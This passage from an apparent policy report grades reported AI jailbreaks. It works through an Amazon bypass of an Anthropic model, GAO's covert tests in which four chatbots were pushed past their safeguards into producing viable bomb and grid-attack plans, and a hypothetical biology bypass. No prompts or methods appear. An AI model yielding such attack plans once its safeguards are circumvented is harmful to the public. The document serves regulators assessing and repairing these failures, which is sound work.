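| Valid report | Amazon's paper: probably. The government's phone call: no | Yes |
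| Urgent report to the regulator | Doubtful, because the link to death or serious disruption is unclear | Not required |
| Reproduction | Amazon's own tests; no known independent test | Anthropic and CAISI tested the safeguards, but neither published a success rate for the technique on the old ones |
| Technique produced the output | Probable: Fable 5 refused the direct request | Probable: the new classifier blocks the technique, but nobody has published a retest on the old safeguards |
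| Output added to the baseline | Possible: comparison incomplete | Unlikely: other models matched the outputs |
| Output contributed to harm | No confirmed harm | No confirmed harm |
| Capability gain | 2 at most | 0 |
| Breadth, ease and cost | Apparently narrow; several manual steps; cost unknown | No effect on a grade of 0 |
| Anthropic's opinion | 0 | 0 |
| Government's opinion | 4 | No grade, but it withdrew the controls |
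| Provisional grade | Emergency 2, repair 2 | Emergency 0, repair 0 |
| Interim measure | Closer monitoring and a targeted patch | None |
| Question for the panel | Could a novice have got this exploit from common tools? | None, unless the government disputes the comparison |

The grade of 2 for June 12 gives the government the benefit of the doubt. Amazon's researchers had obtained exploit code that might let a novice attack a known flaw that normally takes professional skill to exploit, which is the anchor for grade 2. But to support that grade, the government would also have had to name common tools that failed to produce the same code, and there is no sign that it did. A strict assessor would have used Anthropic's 0 until someone tested whether common tools could produce the code.

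The procedure would not have supported suspension on either date, because a regulator should consider suspension only at grade 4. Even if the technique had been both easy to find and easy for beginners to use, the grade would have risen only to 3, which would have supported identity checks or a wider safety margin.

Officials did have a good argument for acting quickly, because Amazon's demonstration showed only the minimum the technique could do. Suppose they had estimated a 5% chance that it unlocked something much worse. At the invented cost of $10 million a day used earlier, a seven-day suspension would break even only if it prevented $1.4 billion of harm in the worse case. That isn't an absurd figure for a model with Mythos-level abilities. But officials would have needed some basis for the 5%, and the quickest way to get one was to have a tester try the technique on harder targets.

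Only the comparison with other models changed the grade between the two dates. Five of the eight models that matched the exploit were Anthropic's own, so the company could probably have run much of this comparison on June 12. With the model offline, a five-member panel would have had seven days to rule, until June 19, which was 11 days before the government lifted the controls.

The 0 for June 30 still needs an independent check, because Anthropic ran the comparison and did not publish its prompts. The repair grade also assumes that the other models were right to answer. Anthropic evidently thinks Opus 4.8 was right to, because it sends Fable 5's blocked requests to that model. If a panel decided that all the matching models should have refused, they would drop out of the second comparison and the repair grade could return to 2.

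The grades would change most if the technique were shown to work on a task that only a Mythos-level model can do. One reproduced example, such as finding an unknown flaw in software that hospitals and banks depend on, would raise both grades to 4. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. CAISI could settle this by publishing what it tested.

This case also shows a limit of the proposed reporting rule. Known flaws and flaws planted by researchers fall far short of a death or a power cut, so Anthropic might have had only to record the finding in its register and count it in a quarterly summary. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of "significant" jailbreaks, but it considered this one minor, so the promise might not have covered it either. The government would still have heard about the bypass from Amazon's chief executive. The procedure would have helped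 mainly after that call, by requiring both sides to compare the same output with the same tools.

### The Government Accountability Office's four tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, usually audits federal programmes, but Senator Maggie Hassan asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on November 18, describes covert tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used chatbots as of April.

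With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb intended to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two of the four chatbots to each scenario. All four had safeguards that refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. GAO got past those safeguards with common techniques, and each chatbot produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. GAO withheld the prompts and did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

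Investigators judged the plans viable after research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also advised them on which parts they could check safely. One expert commanded a big-city fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that, according to GAO's Kevin Walsh, experts had confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attacks would have an effect. The plans also contained errors, including roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have made the targets hard to see (Mascaro, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026). "Viable" therefore meant that an attacker could have used the plan, even if some details were wrong.

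The companies mostly answered that their safeguards had improved since the spring. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI said it improves safety with each release. Mascaro reports that Anthropic took the finding seriously and did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. But Anthropic said it could not verify GAO's results, and it objected to the comparison between models.

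| Step | Illustrative assessment |
|---|---|
| Valid report | Yes, for a company that has the full record; the public version omits the prompts |
| Urgent report to the regulator | Serious enough, but outside the two domains proposed for the start |
| Reproduction | One test per chatbot; no published repeat |
| Technique produced the output | Probable, for the parts that the chatbots first refused |
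| Output added to the baseline | Possible: comparison incomplete |
| Output contributed to harm | None, because GAO did not carry out the plans |
| Capability gain | 1 on the published evidence; perhaps 3 |
| Breadth, ease and cost | Breadth untested; testers' skill unclear; common techniques, so finding one costs little |
| Companies' opinion | 1 (assumed) |
| Regulator's opinion | 3 (assumed; GAO doesn't regulate AI companies) |
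| Provisional grade | Emergency 0 for each chatbot alone, 1 for all four together; repair 1 |
| Interim measure | Closer monitoring, and a retest on current models |
| Question for the panel | Without AI, would the user have needed more skill or just more time? |

The main gap is that the online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes no comparison group of people who attempted the same plans without AI. The summary acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" and says the benefit was speed, because the chatbots assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving time on something the user could already do is grade 1. If the plans replaced the training that an ordinary person would need for a whole attack, they would be grade 3. The grade therefore depends most on whether an untrained person with a search engine could have produced a similar plan.

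The grade is 1 because nobody has measured how much the chatbots added to what an attacker could find elsewhere. That seems far too low for a plan to kill large numbers of people, but the plan's danger already counts under seriousness. A regulator shouldn't leave such a question open for long. It could start by giving a few untrained people 12 hours, a search engine and a harmless planning task that needs similar research. A proper trial with about 20 people using a chatbot and 20 without one would usually detect a difference between success rates of 50% and 10%. In the meantime, if GAO's experts based "weeks or months" on cases they had worked on, their written reasons might also support a higher grade.

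Each chatbot alone gets an emergency grade of 0 because an attacker who lost access to it could get a similar plan from another. If graded separately, all four companies could use this argument, even though all their safeguards had failed. A regulator considering one measure for all four should leave all four out of the baseline, which raises the grade to 1 here. The repair grade already prevents each company from citing the others' failures.

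GAO tested each chatbot only once, in one of two scenarios, so its results are weak evidence about which is safest. One success in one test is compatible with a success rate as low as 5%, and Anthropic's objection to comparing the models is reasonable. Together, though, the four results are good evidence of a problem across the industry. If all four chatbots had the same success rate, four successes in four tests would suggest that it was above 47%, because at 47% four in a row would happen only about 5% of the time.

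Google's point about earlier models is weaker. A new version may have fixed the problem, but only a retest can show that, and the gap of about seven months between the tests and their publication made retesting harder. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies on request. Under the proposed procedure, GAO would have sent each company its own record soon after the test, so that the company could preserve the old model and logs.

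Refusal counts can easily mislead. FedScoop reports that one company, in its defence, sorted the responses to more than 300 of GAO's prompts into three roughly equal groups: benign answers, refusals, and redirections to something less harmful. These groups cover nearly every prompt, yet GAO obtained a usable plan. Either the company misjudged some answers, the rounded figures left out a few harmful ones, or GAO built the plan from answers that looked harmless separately. Assessors should therefore judge what a whole series of conversations produces, as well as the individual answers.

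The tests also expose a gap in the proposed reporting rule, which would start with cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and so would miss ordinary explosives and physical attacks on the grid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to bypass safeguards so that they can design explosive devices and plan attacks. These reports are a good reason to include conventional mass-casualty attacks in the rule from the start, although they don't show that the group used GAO's techniques or that the help made a difference.

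### A confidential bypass in biology

In this hypothetical case, a specialist spends three months looking for a bypass and finds one that gets a model to answer 27 of 30 harmful biology questions. The specialist tells only the developer. An independent tester then succeeds in 24 of 40 attempts with the technique and in none of 40 plain requests. Two biologists read the output and conclude that it would let someone make a mass-casualty weapon they could not otherwise make. The other tools and models on the baseline list do not give the same help, and the developer finds no sign in its logs that anyone else has used the technique.

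| Step | Illustrative assessment |
|---|---|
| Valid report | Yes |
| Urgent report to the regulator | Yes, within 15 days, because the technique is neither public nor in use elsewhere |
| Reproduction | 60% success for a skilled tester |
| Technique produced the output | Probable: no plain request worked, but the tester has not yet compared results with and without a fix |
| Output added to the baseline | Probable: other tools failed, but nobody has run an uplift study |
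| Output contributed to harm | No known misuse |
| Capability gain | 4 |
| Breadth, ease and cost | Works on 90% of the questions; needs skill; cost about $100,000 to find |
| Developer's opinion | 2, because the technique is secret and the user still needs a laboratory |
| Regulator's opinion | 4, because the output could make a mass-casualty attack possible |
| Provisional grade | Emergency 4, repair 4 |
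| Interim measure | Closer monitoring, a targeted patch and identity checks for advanced biology |
| Question for the panel | Does the output replace the practical skill that a novice lacks? |

The evidence for the first link is strong. If plain requests worked more than about 7% of the time, 40 failures in a row would be unlikely. Even at 7%, the technique would account for about 88% of its successes. The second link depends much more on the two biologists, since nobody can safely test whether a person could build the weapon.

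The biology bypass's output is as dangerous as the scale allows, but only one outsider knows how to get it. On Anthropic's scale, the bypass gets no points for discoverability while it stays secret. Suppose the three axes other than capability gain were worth up to 2 points each. The biology bypass might score 4 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and nothing for ease or discoverability, for a total of 6. A public, easy trick that gives attackers very little help in many kinds of cyberattack could score 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other axes, for a total of 7.

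The biology bypass could score even lower if the assessor applied the cyber definition of capability gain literally, because that definition gives higher scores to output that helps experts. If capability gain fell to 2, the total would be 4. A cyber scale can still give a sensible result for this case, but only if the assessor uses its discretionary step to raise the final level above the calculated one.

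Under the scale proposed earlier, the grade is 4 whether or not the technique is secret. Secrecy may also be temporary. If there is a 5% chance each month that someone else finds the technique or that it leaks, the risk over six months is about 26%. If a low grade delayed the repair, a leak would become more likely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that a researcher without a legitimate, well-paid way to report a bypass might sell it.

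Secrecy matters more in choosing the interim measure. Suppose a successful attack would cause $100 billion of harm and a seven-day suspension would cost $70 million. A quick patch with identity checks would cost $2 million over the same week and prevent 90% of the harm. Suspension would prevent the other $10 billion for $68 million more, so it is better only if the chance of an attack that week is above 0.68%. The chance is probably far lower as long as the technique, which took months to find, stays secret. The patch and checks are worth their cost if the chance is above about 1 in 45,000.

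These figures are invented, and the tester would have to confirm that the technique doesn't also get past the identity checks. If someone published it, the grade would stay at 4, but the regulator would have to reconsider suspension the same day. The developer should also act before anyone misuses the technique. When Anthropic promised immediate mitigations for the most severe bypasses, its example was one that attackers were already using to cripple power grids or banks, but waiting for active use of a biological weapon could mean waiting until people were ill.

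Evidence on whether the model's help works in a real laboratory would change the grade most. Researchers could test this by giving novices a harmless task that requires similar practical skills. If those with the bypassed model did no better than those with textbooks, the grade might fall from 4 to 1 or 0. A single harmless task would not cover every step of making a weapon, so the panel should want clear results from several before lowering the grade that far.

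### A checklist of common errors

The errors in this checklist are easy to make on either side of a dispute:

| Error | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Confusing seriousness with severity | The case for a high grade describes a frightening target but names no tool that failed to give the same help |
| Grading the model instead of the bypass | The grade would be the same whatever output was on file |
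| Treating a viable plan as proof of capability gain | Experts checked whether the plan would work, but nobody tried to produce it without the model |
| Making an unfair comparison between models | The developer gives no prompts, number of attempts or level of user skill |
| Excusing one failed safeguard by citing another | Every developer's bypass gets a 0 because the others' models can also be bypassed |
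| Counting refusals instead of results | The developer reports the share of prompts it blocked but not whether the tester got the whole answer |
| Ranking models on too few tests | Each model had one test, or different models had different tasks |
| Assuming that a new version fixed the problem | The developer lists improvements but has not retried the technique |
| Letting secrecy lower the grade | The grade would rise if the reporter published the technique, even though the output would be identical |
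| Blaming a bypass for unrelated harm | The examples of misuse don't show that anyone used this technique or its output |
| Bargaining over the grade | The grade changes after a meeting, but the file contains no new evidence |
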